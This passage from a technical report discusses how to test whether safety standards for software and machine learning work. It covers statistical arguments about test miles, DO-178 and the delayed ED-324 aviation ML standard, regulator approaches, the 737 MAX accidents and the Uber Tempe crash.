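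Another possibility is that the standard makes developers more competent because they read it, look up the methods it mentions and form better habits, even if nobody checks their compliance. The effort of complying may also keep incompetent companies out of the market.

Finally, a standard may work simply by giving certifiers leverage. A company that needs a certificate will listen when an assessor asks for a safer design. The wording of the clauses then matters much less, provided that assessors can tell a safe system from an unsafe one. That condition is hard to meet for machine learning because suitable assessors are scarce.

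It also matters whether a standard aims for correctness or safety. DO-178C is mainly about correctness, since it takes the software's requirements as given. But Graydon and Holloway cite some evidence that faulty requirements are a bigger problem than faulty code. They suggest that each standard's committee, or the regulators who accept the standard, should define what it means for the standard to work.

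### The text, the practice and the recipe

Researchers can study a standard's text, the way companies apply it, or the "recipe" of methods that a developer uses to comply.

The text of a standard is the easiest part to study, because one person can review it without asking any company for records. In *A Strategy for Improving Safety Related Software Engineering Standards*, Fenton and Neil (1998) reported that they had come across more than 250 software standards and found no evidence that any were effective. They were more concerned that most were written so that nobody could ever find out whether they were. The standards concentrated on process and neglected the product, and many requirements were too imprecise to check. Some standards recommended methods that nobody had validated. Users could not work out what risks and benefits to expect, and the documents were too big and badly organised.

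Fenton and Neil compared the defence software standard 00-55 with BS 4792, the British standard for pushchairs. All 28 pushchair requirements concern the pushchair itself, and an assessor can check each one objectively. Eleven of them are about external attributes, such as safety, which depend on how people use the product. Of the 115 requirements in 00-55, 88 concern the process, 13 resources such as staff and tools, and 14 internal properties of the product, leaving none about external attributes.

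The comparison is a little unfair to software, because pushchairs are much alike. Fenton and Neil acknowledge that product standards need well-understood products, and that one standard for ships, bicycles and aeroplanes would be absurd. They wanted separate standards for particular kinds of software. ISO 22737, which has five tests for a driverless shuttle, is closer to the pushchair standard than most AI standards are.

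Making a clause easier to check does not necessarily make it more useful. A draft of IEC 61508 required source code to be "readable, understandable, and testable", so an assessor would have to rely on personal taste. Fenton and Neil suggest replacements such as one line of comments for every four lines of code, or a rating from an independent reviewer after at least three hours on each module. An assessor could check either objectively, but a programmer could meet the first with useless comments. A committee would run the same risk if it replaced "representative training data" with a minimum number of pictures of each kind of pedestrian.

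Fenton and Neil also thought whole standards were too large to evaluate, so they proposed dividing them into "ministandards", each about one thing, such as the safety plan. A ministandard succeeds if closer compliance brings greater benefits and the benefits justify the cost.

A study of how companies apply a standard would use their bug reports and accident records. These records reflect everything that affects the result, including lenient assessors and misread clauses. But companies may refuse to release them for fear of competitors or lawsuits. Graydon and Holloway suggest that a trusted broker could collect them and remove anything that identifies a company.

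For a pedestrian detector, the recipe might consist of a way of collecting images, a test set of a certain size and a monitor for unfamiliar inputs. Findings about a recipe apply wherever developers use it, including under a goal-based standard. They would not show any benefit from certification itself, such as developers working more carefully because they expect an outside audit.

### Four strategies and some proposed experiments

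The most direct strategy is to compare the number of accidents or defects in systems built to different standards. This does not require knowing why a standard works. But serious accidents are rare, and industries that use different standards also differ in other ways. McDermid (2014), in *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests*, considered it infeasible to demonstrate a correlation between standards and accidents.

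Defects are more common than accidents, so they are easier to measure. In *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, Daniels (2014) proposed an experiment on that aviation standard, the predecessor of DO-178C. One team would take existing open-source software, such as OpenSSL, and verify it to Level D. Another would verify it to Level C and then do the extra work for Levels B and A. Researchers would compare the number of defects found with the effort spent. Daniels cites an analysis of military aircraft software that found no significant difference in anomaly rates between Levels A and B, which is reason to doubt that the extra work is always worthwhile. Even if the extra work did find more defects, the experiment would not show whether they could have hurt anyone.

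Researchers can also assess a standard one part at a time. In many case studies, engineers discovered errors when they rewrote requirements in a more formal notation. Habli and Rae (2014), in *Formalism of Requirements for Safety-Critical Software*, list five possible reasons: the notation is more precise, any rewriting would help, the people who do it are experts, they spend more time, or they have better tools. Their proposed experiment would vary each factor separately to see whether people find more errors as that factor increases. If rewriting alone explained the benefit, companies could rewrite requirements in plain English and save a lot of money.

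The clause on representative data raises a similar question, because a team that makes its data more representative usually also collects more of it. An experiment could hold the amount of data constant. Habli and Rae concede that this strategy could lead to the wrong conclusion about a standard whose benefit comes from using all its practices together.

Another strategy is to identify conditions that must hold for a standard to work and then test them. *A formal experiment to assess the efficacy of certification standards* (Wiels, 2014) compares certification to a technique from formal verification, in which engineers check a simplified version of a program that is too complicated to check directly. The simplified version must be sound, meaning that whatever holds for it also holds for the program. It must also be practical to check and not raise too many false alarms. Wiels thinks aviation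 certification does well on practicality and false alarms, but people have found bugs in certified software, so it is not sound. The cause might be a gap in the standard or careless work by someone applying it.

Other participants proposed conditions that involve people:

- Fusani and Lami (2014), in *On the efficacy of safety-related software standards*, asked whether anyone can assess compliance reliably. In their experience as assessors, evaluators had individual ways of interpreting it, and engineers often wrote documents late to show to inspectors.
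- Holloway and Johnson (2014), in *Towards Assessing Necessary Competence*, wanted to test whether regulators can tell strong safety arguments from weak ones, as goal-based standards require. They thought it very unlikely that enough regulators would take part.
- McDermid proposed testing whether higher integrity levels leave less uncertainty than lower ones, first by expert review, then with students and finally with company data.

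If one of these conditions fails, the standard has a problem. Even if they all hold, the standard may not work, because nobody can be sure of having thought of every condition.

The last strategy is to check whether a new edition of a standard solves an old problem. If detectors had been missing skateboarders and a committee added a clause about them, researchers could count the misses before and after the change. They would know they were measuring something important, but they might overlook new problems, such as developers collecting more data on skateboarders and less on wheelchair users.

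Any of these strategies can use historical records, surveys or experiments.

| Method | What it can show | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Historical study | How often rare failures happen, because systems in service have far more exposure than systems on test | Companies record defects differently, and much of the data is private |
| Survey | How assessors interpret a clause and what they know | Few people may reply, the wording of a question can skew the answers, and opinions about a method are weak evidence that it works |
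| Experiment | Cause and effect, because researchers can control other factors | Few professionals volunteer, and results from a short exercise may not apply to a full-size product |

*Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) drew on interviews with 18 experts who worked with DO-178C or a security standard. Such interviews can show how people use a standard, but not how many failures it prevents.

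### How many miles are enough?

A regulator who wants to measure safety directly can use a rule of thumb from the calculation behind the alarm filter's 299 emergencies. If failures are independent, showing with 95 per cent confidence that their rate is below r takes about 3/r units of exposure, such as miles, without a failure. Higher confidence takes more exposure. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) gives 4.61 million successful tests for a failure rate of one in a million at 99 per cent confidence.

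In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the RAND Corporation, applied this to automated cars. In 2013 American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that automated cars do at least as well, a company would need

3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years.

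Showing an improvement is harder. If the cars really had 20 per cent fewer deaths than human drivers, the company would need to drive them about 11 billion miles for an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating the difference at 95 per cent confidence. That would take the fleet about 500 years.

In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes instead. Reading from RAND's graph, he estimated that about a million miles would be enough, although RAND's table gives 1.6 million for reported crashes. Thomas (2016) replied that this holds only if the automated cars meet the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers. Crashes are also an imperfect guide to deaths, because a car could avoid many minor bumps and still be unusually likely to hit a pedestrian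 at speed.

These figures are about whether a fleet is safe. To test a standard, researchers would have to compare cars that follow it with cars that do not. If the standard cut deaths by 20 per cent, they would again need at least 11 billion miles, and more if they had to estimate the death rate without the standard.

No test fleet could drive that far, but Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, so they cover 11 billion in about a day and a half. Once a standard applies to a large share of cars, they will drive enough miles to compare cars that comply with cars that don't. Researchers would need to know which cars comply and to allow for other differences, such as better brakes in newer models. A nuclear protection system may never be called on to act often enough for such a comparison.

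### Software that may have no faults

Engineers often need a failure rate for software long before they have the data to estimate one. Ashmore describes a common practice of assuming an implausibly low rate, such as 10⁻³¹. In his example, a program and a mechanical device back each other up, and the device fails once in 100 times. A separate component fails once in 100,000 times. With the assumed rate for the program, the separate component looks like the weakest point. But if the program also fails once in 100 times, it and the device fail together once in 10,000 times. That is more often than the separate component fails, so engineers should improve the program and device first.

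For some small programs, testing every possible input can settle the matter. Ashmore estimates that a modest computer could do this within a day for a program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags, which have about 134 million combinations. Most software has far too many possible inputs to test this way.

*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) proposes that certification in these cases gives people more confidence that the software has no faults, at least of the kind that could cause a failure of the severity in question. DO-178C has 26 objectives at Level D, 62 at Level C, 69 at Level B and 71 at Level A. Much of the work of meeting them consists of examining documents and code, which does not measure how often the software fails.

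Let p be the probability that the software is fault-free, and let q be the probability that it fails on each demand if it is not. A demand is an occasion when the software has to work, such as a flight. The chance of surviving n independent demands without a failure is

p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ.

With p = 0.9, q = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this is

0.9 + 0.1 × 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.368 ≈ 0.937.

The chance of no failures in a million demands is still 0.9, because fault-free software never fails. If the software certainly had faults, q, the chance of failure on each demand, would have to be about one in ten million to give the same result.

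In practice nobody knows q, so Rushby and colleagues use the value that gives the worst prediction. That value is intermediate, because software with a large q would probably have failed already and software with a tiny q would probably survive for a long time. With p = 0.9, 1,000 demands completed without failure and 9,000 still to come, the worst value of q is about 0.00026, and the chance of surviving all 9,000 is still about 93 per cent.

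An aircraft type may make 100 million flights or more over its lifetime, but certification might include only about 1,000 test flights. Rushby and colleagues argue that regulators can assess safety in stages, which they call "bootstrapping", rather than predict the whole lifetime at once. The test flights can justify six months of service by a small fleet, those six months can justify the next six by a larger one, and so on.

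The theory also gives researchers a specific quantity to measure, p. A standard works if it leads to a high p, and its levels are justified if p rises from each level to the next. Rushby and colleagues suggest asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that met certain DO-178C objectives would ever fail because of flawed requirements. Researchers could also count the systems in service that have never failed in this way. But certifiers may be wrong, and a little-used system may have faults nobody has noticed.

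### Combining earlier evidence with operation

Choosing the worst value of q is an example of conservative Bayesian inference. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it as data come in. When failures are rare, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and few people could justify its exact shape. In the conservative method, the assessor states only a few beliefs and uses whichever prior fits them and gives the most pessimistic answer.

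Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied this to RAND's example. Before road testing, the assessor has confidence θ that the cars meet a goal ε, a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. The assessor wants 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no worse than the human rate, b. In the worst case, the cars either only just meet the goal or are slightly worse than human drivers. The number of miles they must drive without a death is then about

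n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (b − ε),

where 19 is the odds that correspond to 95 per cent confidence. With θ = 0.9, this gives 69 million miles instead of RAND's 275 million. With θ = 0.5 it gives about 273 million, and with θ = 0.1 it gives 476 million.

At θ = 0.95 the cars need no test miles, so the source of θ is crucial. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on the fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that had no safety faults. If an assessor instead chose 0.9 because the company had followed a new ML standard, the argument would be circular, since it would assume that the standard works. The method therefore cannot validate a standard by itself, but it does show how much validation could help. On these figures, good evidence for θ = 0.9 would save about 200 million miles of testing.

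The method requires many more test miles if deaths occur during the test. After 43 deaths, RAND's approach requires about 5 billion miles to support a claim that the death rate is 20 per cent below the human rate, and the conservative approach requires about 79 billion.

Changing the software also requires many more miles of driving. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is 99 per cent confident that the new version is no worse, the new version needs another 19 million miles. If the assessor is only 80 per cent confident, it needs 170 million, which is more than the old version needed, because the strong prior belief applied only to the old version.

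Moving an unchanged car to new conditions has a similar effect. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026), an assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer driving is no more dangerous than winter driving. A thousand winter scenarios without a failure then replace only about 120 summer ones. A company that retrains its network every month might never accumulate much usable evidence.

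### When everyone expects errors

Nobody believes that a pedestrian detector is fault-free, so we can set p = 0, which reduces the formula to (1 − q)ⁿ. If the detector misses one person in 1,000, the chance that it detects all of the next 1,000 people is about 37 per cent, and for the next 10,000 it is less than one in 20,000. A standard might lower q by improving the development process, but it could not realistically raise p much above zero. The explanation of why process-based certification might work in aviation therefore does not apply to the network.

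Zhao and colleagues suggest that confidence might come from a simple safety subsystem without ML that brings the vehicle to a safe stop. In the chemical plant, the old pressure trip could play this role because it had its own sensor. The idea is harder to apply to a car, which has to detect a pedestrian before it can stop for one. If the safety subsystem relies on the same network for detection, it may fail to stop when the network misses a pedestrian, even if its own code is perfect.

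The other option is to replace "fault-free" with "has an error rate below ε", as conservative Bayesian inference already allows. The details of each error then matter. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a classifier that decides whether to interrupt the car's next action. The classifier can raise a false alarm or miss a danger, but a company's log may record only that it made an error.

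Salako and Muhammad found that the worst-case method may not deal with this gap, because it can give results that are far too optimistic. Suppose an assessor has good reason to think that the total error rate is low, but cannot rule out that a good classifier's only errors would be false alarms. If the classifier then misses one danger, it cannot be a good classifier of that kind. In the worst case, all the probability shifts to bad classifiers, and no number of later successes can restore 95 per cent confidence. An assessor who knew only that there had been one error, and not which type, would conclude that a finite run of successes could restore it.

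If the assessor can also show that each kind of error has at least some small minimum probability, confidence can recover. But in one example this takes about a thousand times as many successes as the less detailed analysis suggests.

All these calculations also assume that the results are independent, which is doubtful for a car that makes many decisions on the same stretch of road. Salako and Muhammad modelled an assessor who is not certain that the results are independent. As the run without errors gets longer, the assessor's worst-case confidence rises at first but eventually falls towards zero, because a very long run may mean only that the car has stayed in easy conditions.

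Frequent errors make a standard easier to test, because researchers can count them. Suppose detectors normally miss one pedestrian in 1,000 and a clause on representative data reduces this by 20 per cent. By the formula behind RAND's 11 billion miles, researchers would need about 124,000 independent encounters with pedestrians to have an 80 per cent chance of showing the improvement. They could ask teams to train detectors with and without the clause, then test all the detectors on images that none of the teams had seen. They would need quite a few teams, because differences in skill could easily hide an effect of this size. The experiment would measure only missed pedestrians in test images, so researchers would still need data from real roads to estimate how many collisions the clause prevents.

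## What has aviation's experience shown?

Airliners have flown with software developed to one family of standards, DO-178 and its revisions, since the early 1980s. An aviation committee has spent seven years on a standard for machine learning but, as of December 2026, has yet to publish it.

### How DO-178 changed

The first DO-178 appeared in 1982 and was revised in 1985 (Rushby 2011, *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*). DO-178B followed in December 1992 and DO-178C in December 2011 (AdaCore, *What is DO-178B?*). For the most critical software, DO-178B has 66 objectives and DO-178C has 71, so by this count the last revision was modest. Much of it dealt with programming techniques that had spread since 1992, such as object-oriented languages and formal methods.

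Rushby thinks this pace suited the industry. Investigators examine every accident and incident, and committees can use the lessons in the next edition of a standard. Airliners are also similar to one another, and new generations arrive 10 or 20 years apart, so a slow committee can keep up. Software engineering changes faster, and committees have more trouble keeping up with it.

DO-178B also left out the reasons for most of its objectives. For Level A software, for example, tests must exercise every condition that can change a decision in the code. The obvious purpose is thorough testing, but Rushby points out two others. Developers have to derive the tests from the requirements, so they can reach full coverage only if the requirements are about as detailed as the code. The tests also expose code that no requirement calls for, which matters because supposedly unreachable code has sometimes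 run. Without the reasons, a company could propose a substitute that tests the software thoroughly but doesn't serve the other two purposes. Code coverage means very little for a neural network, so a committee writing an ML standard has to find other ways to serve all three.

### The accident record

Rushby wrote in 2011 that nobody had ascribed a crash in passenger service to software error. In 2014, when more than 22,000 certified jets were in service, Daniels wrote the same about hull losses, accidents that destroy an aircraft or damage it beyond repair.

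Daniels found this surprising, because even Level A software is far from defect-free. But in most of the computer-related incidents Ladkin had collected, the software did what its requirements specified, and the requirements were unsafe in some unforeseen situation. One of Daniels's examples is the Lufthansa A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993. Its software blocked the spoilers and reverse thrust until it detected that the aircraft was firmly on the ground, which happened several seconds late on a wet runway in a shifting wind. Two people died and the aircraft burned out. The accident does not count against the record, because the software met its requirements.

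The record supports the narrow claim that software developed to DO-178B seldom departs from its requirements in a way that brings down an airliner. It is unclear how much of this is due to the standard. Rushby lists other possible causes. Few companies develop aircraft systems, and most of them have long experience. Boeing and Airbus work closely with their suppliers, and FAA-approved engineers check the work throughout development.

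Pilots also make up for failures. When an air data unit failed on a Boeing 777 near Perth and upset the aircraft in flight, the pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally. Daniels worries that the industry has relied less on automation than it supposed, and that crews are becoming less able to cope when automation fails. Daniels also worries about companies that want to drop some of DO-178B's objectives to save money. Some objectives may be unnecessary, but nobody knows which ones prevent accidents.

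The record is also too short to confirm the numerical target that regulators use. They expect a catastrophic failure condition to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Rushby explains where this figure could come from. Suppose a type has 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, which makes about 10⁷ hours in total. If each aircraft has 10 systems with 10 potentially catastrophic failure conditions apiece, and none of these should ever occur, the allowance for each is

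1 ÷ (10⁷ × 100) = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

By the rule of thumb that worked for automated cars, showing with 95 per cent confidence that a function fails no more than once per billion hours would take 3 billion hours without a failure. If all 22,000 jets had the same function and each flew 3,000 hours a year, they would need about 45 years to reach that total.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs with a software function called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. Boeing had added it so that the MAX would handle like older 737s when the nose was high. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In both accidents the sensor gave falsely high readings, and MCAS kept pushing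 the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

The software did what Boeing had specified, but the specification was dangerous. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing had rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two grades below catastrophic. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the activation and counter it. When it tested this in a simulator, it left out the other warnings that a failed sensor would also set off, so the test crews had an easier job than the crews in the accidents.

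Better compliance with DO-178C would not have prevented the problem with MCAS, because other guidelines govern the hazard assessment. Boeing fixed MCAS by changing its requirements. The new version compares readings from two angle-of-attack sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and cannot overpower the pilots.

The accidents spoil aviation's record if a software failure means software behaving in a way that crashes an airliner. They don't if it means only a departure from requirements, a definition passengers have little reason to prefer.

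The accidents also weakened one of Rushby's explanations for the safety record. The FAA lets manufacturers' own engineers do much of its checking, and Rushby thought their knowledge of the systems might outweigh the conflict of interest. After the accidents, Congress passed a law in December 2020 that tightened the FAA's control over such arrangements.

### Seven years on one standard

In June 2019 SAE International, an engineering society that publishes standards, announced G-34, a committee on AI in aviation (SAE International, 2019). G-34 works jointly with WG-114, a working group of EUROCAE, the European counterpart of RTCA.

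According to EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, the group planned to publish an analysis of the existing standards within six months. SAE International issued it 22 months later, in April 2021, as AIR6988, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*. It reviews the standards for aircraft software, hardware and systems and sets out what a new one would need. According to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer's *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, the existing standards have no way to handle requirements that exist only as data, decide whether there is enough training data, or find unintended behaviour.

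The group's next publication, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (AIR6987, December 2024), is a 25-page taxonomy of AI techniques that explicitly offers no guidance or safety objectives. Oddly, it took longer than the gap analysis, even though vocabulary is safe to standardise early.

The standard is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America. The group was on draft 5B in December 2023, when about 40 members met in Brazil and more than 100 joined online. SAE Update (2024) mentions progress in resolving conflicting views. A first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. Draft 7 then went out for public comment from August to mid-September (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025).

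The publication date has slipped at least twice since then. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a date of June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gave the third quarter of 2026. The working group's page now gives 31 December 2026 and still lists the standard as a draft. Worked examples and other supporting material are due in June 2027, so engineers will have to apply the standard without them for six months even if the group meets its latest date.

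### What developers would have to do

The Swiss company Daedalean and the avionics maker Avidyne have developed PilotEye, a camera system for small aircraft that uses a neural network to spot other traffic, including gliders and drones that transmit no signal.

Under draft 7, the developer begins with the usual hazard assessment for the whole aircraft. If the detector needs Level A or B, the developer cannot use ED-324. At Level C or D, the developer treats the network and the processing of its inputs and outputs as one unit with its own requirements, called a "machine learning constituent".

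These requirements depend on the operational design domain. For the traffic detector, the developer would have to state the light, weather and altitudes in which it works, the kinds of aircraft it should recognise, and the distance at which it should detect them. If the description leaves out low sun, it will be unclear whether the detector has to work in it.

The developer then sets quality criteria for the data, decides how to collect and prepare them, and divides them into sets for training, validation and testing. A collection with thousands of airliners against blue sky but only a handful of white gliders against snow would have a gap. A written description of the operating conditions gives an assessor something to compare the data with, which the word "representative" alone does not. Such a description is still hard to write. EASA's guidance has a similar process, but Werner (2026),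 in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, finds that it provides little help with turning assumptions about the whole system into a description for the network.

Developers train the model on powerful computers, but avionics have less memory and processing power, so engineers may convert the trained model to simpler arithmetic or rewrite it in another language before installing it on the aircraft. A small rounding difference could push the score for a distant glider just below the detection threshold. The developer therefore has to show that the installed model performs as well as the trained one. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that checking each piece of software or hardware alone cannot establish this, so engineers have to test the model within the larger system. Ordinary standards, such as DO-178C, still apply to the code.

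Drawn as a diagram, the process is a "W". The first V covers the data and the model, and the second covers the implementation.

The first issue covers only supervised learning, in which people label the training examples, and developers have to freeze the model before it enters service. It excludes models that learn in flight, as well as reinforcement learning, which the group plans to cover in a second issue. It also excludes information security and human factors.

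The limit to Levels C and D makes sense given the target failure rates. Level C is for software whose failure could cause a "major" condition, and the usual target for such conditions is one in 100,000 hours. A fleet of 100 aircraft flying 3,000 hours each per year could demonstrate this rate in one year if it had no failures. The same fleet would need 10,000 years to demonstrate the target rate for the catastrophic conditions at Level A.

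But the limit protects people only if the hazard assessment is right. Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation as "major", the category that corresponds to Level C. It misjudged how pilots would react, and ED-324 does not cover human factors. Developers of the traffic detector could make a similar mistake. They may rate a missed aircraft as a minor problem because the pilot is also looking out of the window, but the pilot may look out less after a few months with a good detector. EUROCAE is preparing a separate report on human factors, but it too is still a draft.

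Both regulators have reservations about ED-324. The FAA thinks it puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on evaluating the finished model. The FAA wants each applicant to set requirements for properties such as the expected error, the statistical confidence in it, and how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. The applicant would then have to show that the installed system meets them. DO-178C also emphasizes process, but people can at least read the code written under it. EASA mainly worries that ED-324 will arrive too late for EASA's own rules.

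### Trying draft guidance on real designs

Aviation regulators have tested some of their ideas on real systems before adopting them, whereas Britain's Ministry of Defence did little such testing before it issued Defence Standard 00-55.

EASA ran two studies with Daedalean. The first used a camera system that guides an aircraft to a runway to examine what performance guarantees a neural network could have and how far existing guidance applied. It led to the W-shaped process and a 104-page report in March 2020. The second, which EASA and Daedalean say ran from July 2020 to May 2021, used a traffic detector. Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* reports that the second study also examined the parts of EASA's framework that the first had left out.

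The second study also examined hardware. Neural networks often run on graphics processors, and the team identified difficulties in making these comply with EASA's guidance for airborne electronics. EASA's *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* says the first edition of the report omitted this analysis. EASA used findings from both studies in the draft guidance it released in April 2021.

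The FAA also worked with Daedalean to study a camera-based landing system for small aircraft. The agency wanted to know whether such a system could serve as a backup if GPS failed, and whether EASA's W-shaped process might suit FAA policy. Daedalean had a product to certify, so it had good reason to favour a process that its systems could pass.

The MLEAP project was less tied to any one product. EASA commissioned it from the French testing laboratory LNE, Airbus Protect and the software company Numalis, and it ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with about €1.5 million in EU funding. The researchers studied three of the hardest requirements in EASA's draft guidance: complete and representative data, performance on new inputs, and robustness. They reviewed existing methods, tried some on complex aviation examples, and proposed a practical version of the W-shaped process. EASA used the early results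 in the 2024 edition of its guidance.

In its guidance, EASA asks developers for a numerical limit on how much worse a model may perform on new inputs. The classical formula for such a limit could require 10¹⁵ training samples, which raises the question of whether developers can meet this requirement in practice. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the expected evidence as a mixture of theoretical analysis and extensive testing, which leaves the assessor to judge how much of each is enough.

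The FAA learned most from an application that a company wanted approved. Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, had a function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Its conventional algorithm needed a lot of computing power, so Collins replaced it with a small neural network. Because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice, the function needed only Level D. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, the training data and procedure, and the test results. The two then agreed on a means of compliance and recorded it in an "issue paper", which the FAA uses to settle questions that its rules do not cover.

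All these projects tested whether developers could follow the guidance and produce the evidence. This is useful, and most committees learn less in advance. But none of the systems had a long service record, so the projects could not show whether the evidence predicts safety.

### EASA's rules and the FAA's roadmap

EASA is writing general rules first and then applying them to products. EASA (2026) sorts AI mainly by how much it leaves to people. Level 1 systems assist them, Level 2 systems act automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention. (These levels are separate from the A to D of DO-178C.)

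EASA's concept papers set out what it expects from applicants before formal rules exist. The second, published in March 2024, covered Levels 1 and 2. In June 2026 EASA published a draft of the third, open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). It adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI (which works with explicit rules and logic). The concept papers are therefore well ahead of ED-324, for which a gap analysis on reinforcement learning is expected to be finished in June 2027.

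On 10 November 2025 EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07. They respond to the EU's AI Act, whose requirements apply to aircraft through aviation law. The proposal covers technical assurance, human factors and ethics for Level 1 and 2 systems, and cites the draft of ED-324. Comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb reported in September that EASA had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* gave its date as 2026.

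The FAA prefers to start with individual products. In its 2024 roadmap, which Bezzecchi and colleagues describe, the FAA tells applicants to use existing processes unless these are clearly inadequate. It will approve frozen models before any that learn in service, and wants companies to begin with less critical functions and lower-risk settings, such as experimental aircraft or cargo flights. It also warns against talking about AI as if it were a person, because the designers remain accountable.

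The FAA's approach suits a technology that regulators do not yet understand well, because they gain experience before writing rules. However, an agreement with one applicant may be little help to the next. EASA's approach gives everyone the same text to work from, but EASA has to write much of it before seeing many products. A company that sells in both the US and Europe may have to satisfy both regulators, and Bezzecchi and colleagues fear that the cost could keep useful systems off the market.

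### Did the slow pace help?

Applicants have not had to wait for ED-324. EASA can set "special conditions" for a product that its rules do not adequately cover, and Britain's Civil Aviation Authority has consulted on one for machine learning. According to its *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems*, existing specifications for small aeroplanes are inadequate for machine learning. In America, companies can use issue papers.

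These routes can be slow, though. According to Daedalean's *Behind the Scenes*, Avidyne applied to the FAA for approval of PilotEye in December 2021, and EASA reviewed it at the same time. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* reported hopes of approval by early 2025. In June 2025 the regulators had completed two of four audits, and AIN's *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* (2025) gave the end of that year as the new date for approval. AOPA, the American pilots' association, described the product as still in certification that October, nearly four years after the application. Some of the delay may have come from the product itself, but the developers were also among the first to work out with two regulators what evidence a neural network needs for approval.

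Delaying a safety product can lead to deaths it would have prevented. Rushby credits the largest recent improvement in aircraft safety to software that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. Such accidents used to cause half of all aviation deaths, and the warnings have largely eliminated them. A good traffic detector might also prevent some collisions, though on a much smaller scale.

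Waiting is much easier to justify at Levels A and B, where there is no agreed method and a wrong one could bring down an airliner. The committee has left these levels out, and so has avoided the mistake of 00-55, which required an unproven method for the most critical software. The delay is harder to justify at Levels C and D, where a provisional document in 2023 or 2024 could have spared early applicants some of the negotiation. The committee could then have used their experience to correct it.

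ED-324 will still be premature in one respect when it appears, because it is based on trials, comments and a few applications, with almost no record of neural networks in service. The committee that wrote DO-178B could draw on ten years of aircraft software developed to earlier editions. The first approved products could supply a service record for neural networks if regulators required operators to report how often a traffic detector missed an aircraft or raised a false alarm, and how many hours it had flown. ED-324's committee would then have evidence from use before it decided whether a second issue should relax the limits of the first.

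## What has the experience of automated driving shown?

Neural networks in aircraft have almost no service record, but driverless cars have covered hundreds of millions of miles on American streets. Their developers can use four standards: ISO 26262 (2011), ISO 21448 (a provisional version in 2019, a full standard in 2022), UL 4600 (2020) and ISO/PAS 8800 (2024). Each new standard covered something the earlier ones had left out, and a fatal crash in 2018 shows some of those gaps.

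### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. A Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system hit and killed her. The safety driver had been looking at a phone.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software switched several times between labelling her a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, it stopped using the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had not designed the software to expect pedestrians outside crossings.

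The software identified the coming collision about 1.2 seconds before impact. But Uber had programmed a one-second delay before hard braking to avoid reacting to false alarms. It had also switched off Volvo's automatic braking while Uber's software was driving. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's inattention. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and poor supervision of its test drivers among the contributing factors.

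The delay was a bad solution to a real problem, unnecessary braking. The golf cart that Bloomfield and colleagues tested sometimes braked for objects at a safe distance because its distance readings varied from one camera frame to the next. They too proposed a delay, so that the cart would brake only after receiving several brake signals in a row.

### One pedestrian, four standards

Under ISO 26262, engineers score each hazard for severity (up to 3), exposure (up to 4) and controllability (up to 3, where 3 means drivers would find the harm difficult or impossible to prevent). The standard sets the ASIL with a table, but adding the scores gives the same answer. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Below that, ordinary quality management is enough.

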